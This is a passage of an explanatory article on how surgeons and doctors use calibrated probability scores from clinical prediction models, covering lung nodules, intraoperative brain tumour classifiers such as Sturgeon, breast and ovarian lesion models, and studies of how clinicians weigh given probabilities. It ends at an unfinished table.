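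With the score, the doctors' average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and all twelve improved. The doctors each read 150 malignant nodules, and the number of these 1,800 readings with an estimate above 65% rose from 946 to 1,136. Among the 1,800 readings of benign nodules, the number fell from 228 to 181, a change of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors' agreement with one another rose from 0.35 to 0.58 on risk categories, but only from 0.44 to 0.52 on what to do next.

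These readings were experimental and did not affect any patient's care. The doctors had no clinical information, not even the patient's age or smoking history, which left more room for software to help than it would have in a clinic. They always saw the score after making their own estimate, so part of the improvement could come from taking a second look. Optellum paid for the study and one of its employees helped to plan it, although researchers without ties to the company analysed the data.

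### Does the score reduce benign resections?

Godfrey and colleagues estimate, based on two papers from 2008 and 2012, that 10% to 15% of lung nodule resections are for benign disease. If surgeons' probabilities were calibrated, the nodules they removed would have had an average cancer probability of 85% to 90%. Because this is an average, a surgeon with an overall benign rate of 12% can still operate on some patients whose chance of cancer is 62%.

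The Vanderbilt group used a decision model to test whether Optellum's score is worth its cost of $600 to $700 per use under Medicare. The modeled patient was a 60-year-old with an 11 mm nodule, seen in a clinic where 65% of nodules are malignant. The accuracy figures came from Kim and colleagues' reader study, in which doctors working alone rated 47% of malignant nodules and 11% of benign ones as high risk. With the score, they rated 60% and 9% as high risk. Assuming that every patient received the care recommended in the American guideline, the model estimated that the score would add an average of 0.03 years of life per patient, or about 11 days, at $4,485 per year of life gained.

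The same inputs give a rough estimate of the effect on benign resections. Among 1,000 patients, doctors alone would send 306 people with cancer and 39 with benign nodules straight to surgery. With the score, they would send 390 with cancer and 32 with benign nodules. The benign share of these operations would fall from 11% to 7.5%, but there would be only seven fewer benign resections per 1,000 patients. More than half of the fall in the percentage comes from operating on more cancers. The calculation leaves out patients who reach surgery later, after a PET scan or an inconclusive biopsy.

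None of this is evidence about real operations. Godfrey and colleagues, one of whom works for Optellum, write that nobody yet knows how clinicians would interact with such tools, and that a better risk estimate doesn't help patients unless it changes their care. The benefit also shrinks as doctors get better at judging nodules themselves. In the Godfrey model, the score was no longer cost-effective at the usual American threshold of $100,000 per year of life once doctors on their own rated more than 65% of malignant nodules as high risk. Stephen Deppen, the study's senior author, told Vanderbilt Health that the software may not help a specialist who sees 20 nodules a day. He expects a larger effect among generalists, who could use it to sort out the easy cases and refer the difficult ones.

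Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania designed a randomised trial of how Optellum's estimate affects doctors' decisions. The registry entry, Abramson Cancer Center's *Assessment of a Radiomics-based Computer-Aided Diagnosis Tool for Pulmonary nodulES (ARCADES)* (NCT05968898), describes 300 patients with a newly discovered nodule of 8 to 30 mm. Half receive usual care, and for the other half the doctor also gets a report with the estimate. Primary completion is expected on 31 December 2026. A larger British study, whose protocol is *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool*, plans to include 2,000 patients at 12 hospitals. It is observational, and its main outcome is how many patients with benign nodules, and how many with cancer, doctors would discharge straight after the first scan.

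The Pennsylvania trial can show whether doctors order different tests when they have the score, but it is probably too small to show whether the score reduces benign resections. If a third of the patients in each group had surgery and 12% of the resections were benign, each group would have six benign resections. Even if the score halved that number, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance. A larger trial would also have to count cancers treated late, because surgeons can always reduce benign resections by waiting longer. In the Vanderbilt model, 4% of the cancers that doctors chose to watch became inoperable.

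## Brain tumours: acting on a classifier's confidence score during surgery

A neurosurgeon who has opened the skull usually knows there is a tumour but not its type, which affects how much to remove. Removing more can lengthen survival but can also cause permanent neurological damage. *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how the type matters. Doctors consider diffuse midline glioma with an H3K27 mutation incurable, so the surgeon should mainly take tissue for diagnosis and protect the patient's quality of life. In type A ependymoma at the back of the brain, removing all of the visible tumour improves the prognosis. In medulloblastoma, another childhood tumour, removing all of the tumour has little benefit over removing nearly all of it.

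Surgeons currently rely on scans and a frozen section, in which a pathologist freezes a piece of the tumour, slices it and examines it under a microscope during the operation. The result is sometimes inconclusive, and later tests sometimes overturn it. Some patients then need a second operation, and others turn out to have had more radical surgery than they needed. Laboratory tests of the tumour's DNA are more precise but slow. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) reports an average wait of 33 days at one English centre.

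Several groups have built classifiers that identify a brain tumour's type from its DNA within about 90 minutes. The confidence score is about the tumour's type, not whether it is cancer. If the classifier is calibrated, a score of 0.95 for ependymoma means there is a 95% chance that the tumour is an ependymoma and a 5% chance that it is something else, which might call for less surgery.

### How Sturgeon turns tissue into a score

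In the Netherlands, Vermeulen and colleagues developed a classifier called Sturgeon. The surgeon removes a sample about 5 mm across, which staff divide between the pathologist and the sequencing laboratory. Technicians extract the DNA in 17 to 20 minutes and load it into a nanopore sequencer, a portable device that reads DNA strands as they pass through tiny pores. The device also detects methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on the DNA that differs between tumour types. The usual laboratory test measures about 450,000 methylation sites, but a sequencer running during an operation covers only 0.5% to 4% of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

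Sturgeon's neural network therefore has to work with whichever sites a sequencing run covers. The developers had 2,801 reference profiles, far too few for training, so they simulated 36.8 million short sequencing runs by drawing sites from these profiles and flipping a tenth of the readings to imitate errors. The trained network takes a few seconds on a laptop to produce a raw score for each of 91 classes, most of them tumour types and the rest normal or reactive tissue.

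The developers calibrated the scores by temperature scaling, which divides every raw score z by the same number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all classes j

Suppose there are only three classes, with raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The leading class has a probability of 94% at T = 1 and 74% at T = 2, but the classifier names the same tumour either way. The developers chose the T that best matched the probabilities to the correct answers. On test data, this reduced the expected calibration error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2.

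An error of 0.2 points is tiny, but it was measured on simulated runs from the same reference collection. Sturgeon also reports the result of whichever of its four separately calibrated networks is most confident. Choosing the highest of four scores tends to favour scores that are too high, so the final score may be poorly calibrated even if each network is well calibrated.

Vermeulen and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.95. If no class reaches it, the classifier gives no diagnosis (an abstention). They also treated a confident result of normal tissue as unclear, because the surgeon had sampled a tumour.

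### The results in 2023

Sturgeon gave the correct diagnosis for 45 of 50 stored samples, using the equivalent of 20 to 40 minutes of sequencing, and gave no diagnosis for the other five. The researchers then used it during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals, 20 of them on children. It gave 18 correct diagnoses, and the other seven results did not reach the cut-off, so neither group included a confident wrong diagnosis.

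The surgeons learned the result in only two of the 25 operations. In both, the pathologist had already reported an ependymoma from the frozen section. Sturgeon then identified a specific type of ependymoma in each child, and a laboratory methylation test later confirmed both results. Vermeulen and colleagues reasonably argue that an independent test reduces the risk of misdiagnosis and gives the surgeon more certainty. But the frozen section already supported the same operation, radical removal, so these two cases are not evidence that Sturgeon changed the surgery or improved the outcome.

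### What to do after an abstention

When the classifier abstains, the surgical plan based on the scans, the frozen section and the tumour's location stands until there is better information. An abstention is not evidence that the tumour is harmless or that removing it would do little good.

Some causes of abstention are easy to fix. In four of the seven abstentions, the sample contained too little tumour. In simulations, more sequencing of the same tissue doesn't seem to help, but a sample from another part of the tumour might, and Deacon and colleagues note that testing one adds little delay. After its fourth operation, the Dutch team began extracting DNA from up to three parts of each sample where possible, while the pathologist checked which part contained the most tumour. Another sample would probably not have helped with the other three abstentions, which involved two unusual tumours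 and one type that was missing from the reference data.

Surgeons rarely stop to wait for a result, according to *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* (Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues, 2026). They keep removing tumour and need the result before they reach tissue that would be dangerous to damage. If it hasn't arrived by then, a sensible default is to remove what every plausible diagnosis would justify removing, and to leave any part that is dangerous to remove if removing it would help under only some of those diagnoses. Surgeons can remove more tumour in a second operation, but they cannot restore damaged brain tissue.

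This default has a drawback, as one of Deacon and colleagues' cases shows. A surgeon removed only part of a child's tumour while waiting for the full diagnosis. Nineteen days later the laboratory identified an ependymoma, and the child needed another operation. Nanopore sequencing had correctly identified the tumour during the first operation, but the study's rules did not allow the researchers to tell the surgeon.

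### How often is a confident diagnosis wrong?

Vermeulen and colleagues also ran Sturgeon on 415 sequencing runs published by another group, from 382 samples. At or above the cut-off of 0.95, it made 252 correct calls and 8 wrong ones. About 3% of the confident calls were wrong, which is consistent with a claim of at least 95% accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6%, so it does not quite rule out an error rate above 5%.

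Four of the eight errors came from repeated runs of a single sample, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. Counting each run separately makes the interval look more precise than it is, because runs of the same tumour tend to be right or wrong together. In another of the eight errors, the classifier confused two types of hormone-producing pituitary tumour.

The error rate of 3% is an average over all scores from 0.95 to 1. It doesn't show that a score of 0.99 is right 99% of the time, and checking that claim takes far more cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent calls would be 0.99 to the power n. This falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 calls without a single mistake, and more if there are any mistakes:

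| Wrong calls | Calls needed to show an error rate below 5% | Calls needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The 63 confident calls on stored and live samples in 2023 were all correct, which is just enough to support a claim of 95% accuracy if the samples are pooled. Supporting a claim of 99% would take 300 confident calls without an error. That would require more than 400 operations, since only 72% of the live operations produced a confident call. Even a classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of making 300 calls without an error.

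Ideally, surgeons would have this evidence for each tumour type, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time overall can be right much less often for one rare type. A single hospital is unlikely to collect 300 cases of a rare childhood tumour. A surgeon who sees 0.99 on the screen should therefore treat it as a strong result whose exact error rate is unknown.

### Tumour types the classifier doesn't know

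Sturgeon's probabilities always add up to 100% across its 91 classes. If a patient's tumour belongs to none of them, any diagnosis Sturgeon gives will be wrong, and the best it can do is abstain. Vermeulen and colleagues found that scores for unknown types were usually low, as in the one live operation on such a tumour. Sturgeon could still give a wrong diagnosis a high score, and temperature scaling cannot prevent this because the developers fitted it only to known types.

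*Nanopore-based DNA methylation profiling for rapid molecular classification of NOS/NEC CNS tumors* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these mistakes in a study of 34 tumours, most of which pathologists had been unable to classify by the usual methods. Sturgeon gave one tumour a score of 0.98 for a type of childhood high-grade glioma. A laboratory methylation test identified it as a recently defined glioneuronal tumour (a mixture of nerve-like and supporting cells), which was not among Sturgeon's classes. The two types have similar methylation patterns, which explains the high score.

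A classifier's 99% accuracy may not hold if even a few patients have tumour types missing from its reference collection. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 patients have types in the collection, that all of them receive a confident diagnosis and that 1% of these diagnoses are wrong. That is about ten errors. If a third of the other 30 patients also receive a confident diagnosis, there are ten more errors, and the error rate among confident diagnoses doubles to about 2%. Sturgeon's reference collection dates from 2018, and specialists have since added many new classes, so a hospital should ask which types its version includes.

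### Samples with too little tumour

Most of the reference samples contained 40% to 85% tumour cells. Vermeulen and colleagues simulated samples with less tumour by mixing in DNA from normal tissue. Below about 50% tumour, the classifier more often abstained or reported normal tissue, but it rarely named the wrong tumour. Samples with this little tumour are fairly common. Among 44 children whose samples a pathologist examined during surgery, six had samples below 50% tumour and five had samples at around 50%.

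A classifier can confidently report normal tissue when the sample contains tumour. Hu and colleagues describe three slow-growing gliomas that were classified as normal tissue, with scores above the cut-off, because the tumour cells were scattered among healthy brain cells. A surgeon who relied on such a result might stop operating with tumour still in place. For the same reason, surgeons cannot use these classifiers to check whether tumour remains at the edge of the area they have removed. In *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data*, Brändl, Steiger and colleagues (2025) write that all current sequencing methods fail at this task.

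### Could a pathologist accept a lower score?

Vermeulen and colleagues expect hospitals to use Sturgeon alongside a pathologist, who would weigh its result against the tissue under the microscope, the patient's history and the tumour's location. They argue that this could make a score below 0.95 acceptable. Suppose the score is 0.80 for ependymoma and 0.20 for medulloblastoma, or odds of 4 to 1. If the pathologist sees features that are nine times as common in ependymoma, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97%. If the features are twice as common in medulloblastoma, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the surgeon should not rely on the diagnosis.

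This is a good argument as long as the pathologist's reading is independent of the score. A pathologist who has seen "ependymoma, 0.80" may think ambiguous cells look more like ependymoma than they do, a form of automation bias. The calculation then counts the classifier's output twice. Pathologists could reduce this risk by recording their own diagnosis before looking at the score.

Lowering the cut-off also means accepting less confident diagnoses. In simulations based on 68 childhood tumours with a clear laboratory result, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 raised the share of correct diagnoses after about 25 minutes of sequencing from 86.2% to 95.3%, and the share of wrong diagnoses from 0.5% to 2.0%. About one in seven of the additional diagnoses was wrong, so the pathologist's check matters most for these.

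The right cut-off also depends on what the surgeon would do with the answer. Confusing some related tumour types would not change the operation, so a score of 0.80 may be high enough. Mistaking an incurable midline glioma for an ependymoma could lead to a dangerous attempt at complete removal, so even 0.95 may be too low. A single cut-off for all 91 classes does not account for this difference, much as the fixed cut-offs for lung nodules do not account for differences between patients.

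### ROBIN and MethyLYZR

Deacon and colleagues' system, ROBIN, runs Sturgeon alongside two other classifiers. The team tested it on 50 tumours during surgery in Nottingham. Within an hour of sequencing, at least two classifiers had reached a confident result in 38 cases (76%). After 24 hours, 45 of the 50 diagnoses (90%) were correct.

Deacon and colleagues found that Sturgeon, with its cut-off set at 0.80, tended to "overconfidently misclassify" tumours and to switch between classes during sequencing. If its scores were calibrated at every stage, a confident diagnosis would seldom change as more data arrived. A surgeon should therefore be wary of acting as soon as a score crosses the cut-off, especially if a different class had the highest score a few minutes earlier.

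Requiring two classifiers to agree should remove some of these errors. It offers less protection against tumour types missing from their training data, because all three classifiers were trained on the same reference collection. None of the three included the glioneuronal tumour type in Hu and colleagues' study.

Brändl and colleagues took a simpler approach with MethyLYZR. It uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each tumour type as the sequencer reads more methylation sites, and it ignores missing sites. The process takes less than an hour, including about 15 minutes of sequencing. In 75 sequencing runs from 51 patients, 73 results exceeded the cut-off, and 69 of those (94.5%) were correct. The researchers carried out the full process in an operating-room setting for only ten samples.

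MethyLYZR's cut-off is 0.6 and Sturgeon's is 0.95. The share of wrong calls above the cut-off was 5.5% for MethyLYZR in this test and 3% for Sturgeon in the outside data, a much smaller difference than the cut-offs suggest. A surgeon therefore cannot apply one system's cut-off to another. Deacon and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet convert the scores of different classifiers to a common scale. These results can't establish which classifier is better, because the tests involved different patients and MethyLYZR's developers had merged the 91 classes into 44 broader ones.

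### Did the operation change?

Most studies of these systems cannot answer this question because surgeons never saw the results. This was true of ROBIN. Mittelbronn (2026), in *Neurooncology*, makes the same criticism of Rapid-CNS2, a related system that its developers tested on 301 samples, 18 of them during surgery. *Intraoperative DNA methylation classification of brain tumors impacts neurosurgical strategy* (Djirackor, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2021) reports, despite its title, only that the diagnosis "would have supported" a different strategy in 12 of 20 patients, which is a judgement about what surgeons could have done.

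Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues have since evaluated Sturgeon in children's surgery with the results available to surgeons. In most cases the result supported the planned operation, and in others it led to a meaningful change of strategy. This is the best evidence so far that surgeons act on the score. The study also found that using Sturgeon was associated with fewer repeat operations, but differences between patients or other improvements in care could also explain this. Several of the researchers had helped to develop Sturgeon, so confirmation from other hospitals would help.

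Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate that about 10% to 20% of operations change, citing the studies by Djirackor, Deacon and Sie. Only Sie's study provides much evidence about actual changes, so the estimate is less well supported than the three citations suggest.

If the estimate is right, the error rate among operations where the diagnosis changes the plan matters more than the overall error rate. Suppose that 100 operations each have a confident diagnosis, that three of the diagnoses are wrong and that 15 lead the surgeon to change the plan. A wrong diagnosis is more likely than a correct one to conflict with the scans and the frozen section, so the errors may be concentrated among those 15 operations. In the worst case, all three errors would be there, and a fifth of the changes would be mistakes. That possibility is a good reason to look at the slide again, or test a second sample,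 before abandoning a plan that the other evidence supports.

A correct diagnosis may still leave the surgeon unsure how much tumour to remove. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues think the case for complete removal is strong in atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour, an aggressive childhood cancer, but they acknowledge that the evidence for the types of medulloblastoma is limited and retrospective. They describe a child whose frozen section suggested the rhabdoid tumour but did not rule out medulloblastoma. Sequencing supported the diagnosis of rhabdoid tumour, and the surgeon continued towards complete removal. They acknowledge that some surgeons would have done the same without the sequencing result.

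To separate such cases from real changes, they propose studies that record the surgeon's intended strategy and compare it with the operation performed. They also want researchers to track neurological damage, repeat surgery and patients' own reports of their health. They warn that a controlled trial may soon become difficult, because surgeons may regard sequencing as standard before anyone has shown that it helps patients.

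## Breast and ovarian lesions: when a low probability means less surgery

Surgery is the usual treatment in the three examples here, and developers built the models to find patients who could safely have less of it. The cut-offs are therefore much lower than those for lung nodules and brain tumours, where the question was mostly whether a probability was high enough to justify an operation. At a cut-off of 2%, a surgeon accepts up to 49 unneeded operations for each cancer treated, compared with 19 at 5%.

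### High-risk breast lesions found on needle biopsy

A suspicious mammogram usually leads to a needle biopsy. *Using artificial intelligence to improve early breast cancer detection* (Conner-Simons, 2017) reports that about 70% of the lesions are benign, 20% malignant and 10% "high-risk". A high-risk lesion contains abnormal cells that are not cancer, but the needle may have missed cancer nearby. Some surgeons therefore remove every high-risk lesion, and about 90% of these lesions turn out to be benign. Others remove only the types with higher cancer rates, such as atypical ductal hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts.

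In 2017, Manisha Bahl and colleagues in Boston published a model that estimates the chance of finding cancer in a high-risk lesion. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its inputs include the patient's age, family history and earlier biopsies, the type of lesion, and words from the pathologist's report, such as "severely atypical". The data covered 1,006 lesions, of which 115 (11%) proved to be cancer. The researchers trained the model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the other 335.

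Ferre and Kuzmiak (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Malignant Upgrade*, report that 92 of the 335 lesions fell below the 5% cut-off and that one of the 92 was cancer. The model missed one of 38 cancers (2.6%, 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 14%). Surgeons following the model would have avoided 91 of 297 benign resections (31%).

The model put 97% of the cancers above the cut-off. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *Machine Learning Identifies Breast Lesions Likely to Become Cancer* (2017), wrongly describes the model as "accurate in 97 percent of its predictions". The model classified only 128 of the 335 lesions (38%) correctly, because a cut-off this low leaves most benign lesions above it. Of the 243 lesions that surgeons would still have removed, 206 were benign.

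How much a hospital gains from the model depends on which lesions it removes now. If it removes every high-risk lesion, using the model would let nearly a third of the women with benign lesions avoid surgery, but would miss one cancer. If it removes only the traditionally riskier types, it already finds 79% of the cancers, or about 30 of 38. Using the model would find seven more, but might mean more operations.

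Conner-Simons reported in 2017 that radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital would start using the model within a year. In a review eight years later, Ferre and Kuzmiak found no test of it at another hospital. They found two other models for the same decision, each from a single hospital. In *Prediction of Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia Upgrades Through a Machine Learning Approach* (2018), Harrington, diFlorio-Alexander and colleagues studied only atypical ductal hyperplasia, while Aslan and colleagues included several types of lesion.

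| Model | Cancers missed | Benign resections avoided | Cancer rate among lesions left in place (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahl and colleagues | 1 of 38 | 91 of 297 | 1% (0% to 6%) |
| Harrington and colleagues | 1 of 30 | 16 of 98 | 6% (0.1% to 29%) |
| Aslan and colleagues | 9 of 23 | 71 of 71 | 11% (5% to 20%) |

The third model would have left nine of 23 cancers in place, despite its impressive number of avoided operations. Even these results are probably too optimistic, because they cover all 94 lesions and the researchers had held back only 19 for testing. Ferre and Kuzmiak rated Bahl's study at unclear risk of bias and the other two at high risk. They also found little information on calibration, which matters greatly for a rule based on a 5% probability.

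RSNA cites the researchers' comparison of a 5% risk of cancer with the risk for lesions that radiologists call "probably benign" on a mammogram. Those lesions have less than a 2% chance of cancer, and doctors follow them with repeat imaging instead of a needle biopsy. The researchers suggest that women might accept a slightly higher risk to avoid an operation. This is reasonable, since surgery does more harm than a needle biopsy and a surgeon can still remove the lesion if it changes. "Cancer" in these studies also includes ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the malignant cells have not spread beyond the ducts and a delay may do less harm.

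### Skipping surgery after drug treatment

Many women with breast cancer now have drug treatment before surgery. The drugs sometimes destroy all of the cancer, and the surgeon removes tissue that no longer contains any. *RESPONDER AI*, a project description from the German Research Foundation (DFG), says that about 30% of women have moderate, persistent pain two years after breast-conserving surgery with removal of the first lymph nodes. It estimates that about 10% of all breast cancer patients could avoid surgery if doctors could tell who had no cancer left after drug treatment.

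A needle biopsy alone doesn't seem to be enough to rule out remaining cancer, because small scattered remnants are easy to miss. *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer* reports that biopsies missed 29 of 78 remaining cancers in MICRA, a Dutch trial. In another trial, NRG-BR005, all patients had a biopsy of the tumour site and then surgery. Only 78.3% of the women with a clear biopsy were free of cancer, according to *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*.

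André Pfob, Joerg Heil and colleagues in Germany tried to improve on this with an algorithm that combines the biopsy result with information about the patient, the scans and the original tumour. They used vacuum-assisted biopsy, which uses suction to take larger samples through the needle. The ASCO Post's *Can An Intelligent Vacuum-Assisted Biopsy Algorithm Reliably Identify Patients With Breast Cancer* reports the 2022 results but not the probability cut-off behind them. In the 318 women whose data the researchers used to develop the algorithm, it missed 5.2% of remaining cancers (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 9.6%), compared with 32.8% for the vacuum biopsy alone. It also correctly identified 37.5% of the women who had no cancer left.

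The 5.2% miss rate is the share of cancers that the algorithm missed. A woman deciding whether to skip surgery needs to know the chance that she still has cancer after the algorithm has cleared her. The percentages imply that 174 of the 318 women had cancer left and 144 did not, so the algorithm cleared 9 women with cancer and 54 without. About 14% of the women it cleared (9 of 63) therefore still had cancer, with a confidence interval from roughly 7% to 25%. This is far above the 2% or 5% discussed for high-risk lesions.

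The researchers then tested the algorithm on 45 women from outside the development group. It missed none of the 25 who had remaining cancer, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 13.7%. It cleared eight of the other 20. The evidence that a cleared woman can skip surgery therefore comes from only eight women, and the true rate of cancer among cleared women could still be as high as 37%. A statistical test found no significant miscalibration, but with so few low probabilities, it was unlikely to detect any at the bottom of the range.

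Since 2024, Pfob and Heil's group has had funding for RESPONDER AI, a prospective trial at several hospitals that tests whether the algorithm can match surgery at ruling out remaining cancer. The trial does not appear to have reported results yet. If it succeeds, the researchers want a randomised trial of leaving out surgery.

*Selective Elimination of Breast Surgery for Invasive Breast Cancer* (2025) reports on an American trial at seven centres, which did not use the algorithm, in which women had radiotherapy and no breast surgery after a clear vacuum biopsy. *De-escalation of breast surgery for early stage breast cancer* recounts that 31 of the 50 women enrolled had a clear biopsy, and none of the 31 had a recurrence in the breast over a median of 55.4 months. This encouraging result suggests that radiotherapy may deal with some of the cancer that biopsies miss. But zero out of 31 is compatible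 with a recurrence rate of up to 11%, and the trial had no comparison group.

The results were worse where doctors relied on scans without a biopsy. *Optimizing Post-Neoadjuvant Treatment in Early Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* describes a British and a French series. Within five years, the cancer came back locally in 21% and 23% of women who had only radiotherapy, compared with 10% of those who had surgery and radiotherapy. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, and overall survival was similar.

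The tissue removed in surgery also shows which women have remaining invasive cancer, and these women live longer if they get further drugs. *ASO Author Reflections*, a commentary on MICRA, gives this as one reason researchers still disagree about how many missed cancers are acceptable. For now, leaving out surgery belongs in clinical trials or similarly controlled studies, as *Breast Cancer Surgery*, a review from May 2026, recommends.

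### Ovarian masses and the 10% cut-off

A woman with a mass on an ovary can have repeat ultrasound scans, ordinary surgery by a general gynaecologist, or a larger operation by a cancer surgeon. Doctors generally avoid a needle biopsy when the mass might be an early cancer, because the biopsy can spread malignant cells. The probability estimated from the scan and blood test therefore matters more than it does for a breast lesion.

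ADNEX, the regression model whose calibration was discussed at the start, has nine inputs. *Role of Imaging Techniques in Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* lists the woman's age, the blood marker CA-125, several ultrasound measurements such as the size of the mass and its largest solid part, and whether the hospital is a cancer referral centre. The referral-centre input adjusts the probability for how common cancer is among the hospital's patients. ADNEX also divides the probability of cancer among borderline tumours, early cancer, advanced cancer and cancer that has spread from elsewhere.

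Among the 894 women described earlier, 20 cancers fell below the usual 10% cut-off, or 4.6% of all the cancers (95% confidence interval about 3% to 7%). The comparison was between two kinds of surgery, and a woman below 10% would still have had her tumour removed, so the result does not justify leaving a mass with a 9% probability of cancer in place. A surgeon who plans only to watch a mass needs a lower cut-off.

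Most tests of ADNEX have the same limitation. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer in patients managed surgically*, a 2020 multicentre study that also followed women who had no operation, notes that nearly all earlier studies included only women who had surgery. Those studies found good calibration overall but did not report it for each hospital. Overall calibration can look good even when probabilities are too high in one hospital and too low in another, because the errors can cancel out.

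Results from one Chinese cancer centre, where non-experts did the ultrasound scans, show how badly the low end can go wrong. *Estimating the risk of malignancy of adnexal masses* reports an AUC of 0.97 and gives the model's sensitivity and specificity at several cut-offs. Applied to 1,000 women, 340 of them with cancer (the share that the reported figures imply), they work out as follows:

| Cut-off | Cancers below it | Benign masses below it |
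|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 | 459 |
| 5% | 27 | 580 |
| 39.2% | 44 | 645 |

About 19 cancers and 121 benign masses had predicted probabilities between 3% and 5%, so roughly 13% of the women in that range had cancer. The model's ranking was excellent, but a surgeon who took "4%" literally would have underestimated the risk by a factor of three. The study calls 39.2% the optimal cut-off because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Compared with a 5% cut-off, it would spare 65 more women with benign masses an operation but miss 17 more cancers, which is worse overall if a missed cancer counts for more than four unneeded operations.

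The British ROCkeTS study compared the main ovarian cancer tests in women newly referred to hospital. Among premenopausal women, 5.7% of whom had cancer, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.89 and the older Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) had an AUC of 0.85, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* reports that the ADNEX probabilities were too low, as they were in the 894 women. Underestimates are the more dangerous error when a low probability means less surgery. About two-thirds of the ROCkeTS participants came through the urgent pathway for suspected cancer, according to *A Cost Consequence Analysis of Seven Diagnostic Strategies for Ovarian Cancer*, so the results may not apply to women whose mass is found by chance.

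*Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* tested ADNEX in the routine care of 966 women in Denmark, at 13 ordinary hospitals and clinics and one specialist centre. It recommends a 15% cut-off outside the specialist centre, which would refer about 14% of women to a cancer surgeon and find about 63% of the cancers. At least 96% of the women below the cut-off had no cancer, compared with 95% for RMI, but these figures are high mostly because cancer was uncommon to begin with.

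Gynaecologists therefore have no single agreed cut-off. *Diagnostic Models Combining Clinical Information, Ultrasound and Biochemical Markers for Ovarian Cancer*, a 2022 review based on Cochrane methods, advises against RMI and leaves each health system to choose between ADNEX and another test, ROMA, according to how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Bakir and colleagues report that ADNEX still outperforms many AI models for ovarian masses. However, ADNEX is less sensitive for borderline and early-stage tumours, according to *Preoperative Risk Stratification of Adnexal Masses*. This matters because women with early cancer have the most to lose from a delay.

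### A 2% cut-off for 1,000 women

Suppose 1,000 women would normally have surgery, but their surgeons decide not to operate on anyone whose predicted probability of cancer is below 2%. If the model is calibrated, fewer than 2% of the women below the cut-off have cancer. If 200 women fall below it, surgeons can expect to leave fewer than 4 cancers in place and avoid more than 196 benign resections. If all 1,000 did, they could expect to leave fewer than 20 cancers in place and avoid more than 980 benign resections.

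A 2% cut-off avoids at least 49 operations for each cancer left in place, and usually more, because many of the women will have probabilities well below 2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the operation. If follow-up finds most of the cancers while they are still curable, the harm from missing one is mainly the delay, and a 2% cut-off may be too cautious.

All of this depends on calibration at the lowest probabilities, where validation studies have the least data. Bahl's group found one cancer among 92 lesions below 5%, but the confidence interval for the cancer rate extends to 5.9%. If 1,000 such women skipped surgery, anywhere from almost none to 59 could have a cancer left in place. The test was too small to confirm the model's 5% cut-off, let alone one of 2%.

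To show with 95% confidence that the cancer rate below a cut-off is under 2%, researchers need 149 women below it with no cancers, or 236 with one. In Pfob and Heil's outside test, the algorithm cleared 8 of 45 women. At that rate, a study would need about 840 women to have 149 below the cut-off. A study can therefore have hundreds of patients and a narrow confidence interval for its AUC but almost no evidence about the patients who would go without surgery.

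### Why a missed cancer looks worse than an unneeded operation

When a resected lesion turns out to be benign, the pathologist's report arrives within days and is usually good news. The patient may have a scar and lasting pain, but the surgeon warned her about both, and the operation was reasonable given what anyone knew beforehand. She is unlikely to think a mistake harmed her.

A missed cancer is found months or years later, when a scan changes or the woman feels a lump. By then the tumour may have grown or spread, and her records contain an old scan, a low probability and a decision not to operate. Once the diagnosis is known, the early signs look more obvious than they were, and the case can become a negligence claim. The 49 or more women who avoided an unnecessary operation cannot know that they did. A surgeon who learns mainly from complaints will hear about the one cancer and tend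 to operate at lower probabilities than the harms and benefits justify.

The delay also distorts the research. Surgery gives every patient a definite diagnosis, but for women who had no operation, the result depends on how long researchers followed them. The Danish ovarian study counted a mass as benign after 12 months without cancer, and the breast studies used two years. If a cancer appeared later, the model's benign prediction would still count as correct, making the model look safer than it was.

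If a woman chooses to leave in place a lesion with a 2% probability of cancer, the date of her next scan is therefore part of her treatment. Her surgeon should record that date along with the probability, the cut-off and her reasons for declining surgery, and agree with her in advance what change on the scan would lead to an operation.

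## Experiments on how doctors weigh a probability they are given

A surgeon usually has her own estimate when she sees a model's output, and she has to combine the two. Researchers have tested how well doctors do this, though mostly with primary care doctors and radiologists.

### Starting estimates are often far too high

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. The practitioners read short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In the breast cancer case, a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors comes for an annual visit. The table gives the median estimates and, in brackets, the range the evidence supports.

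| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
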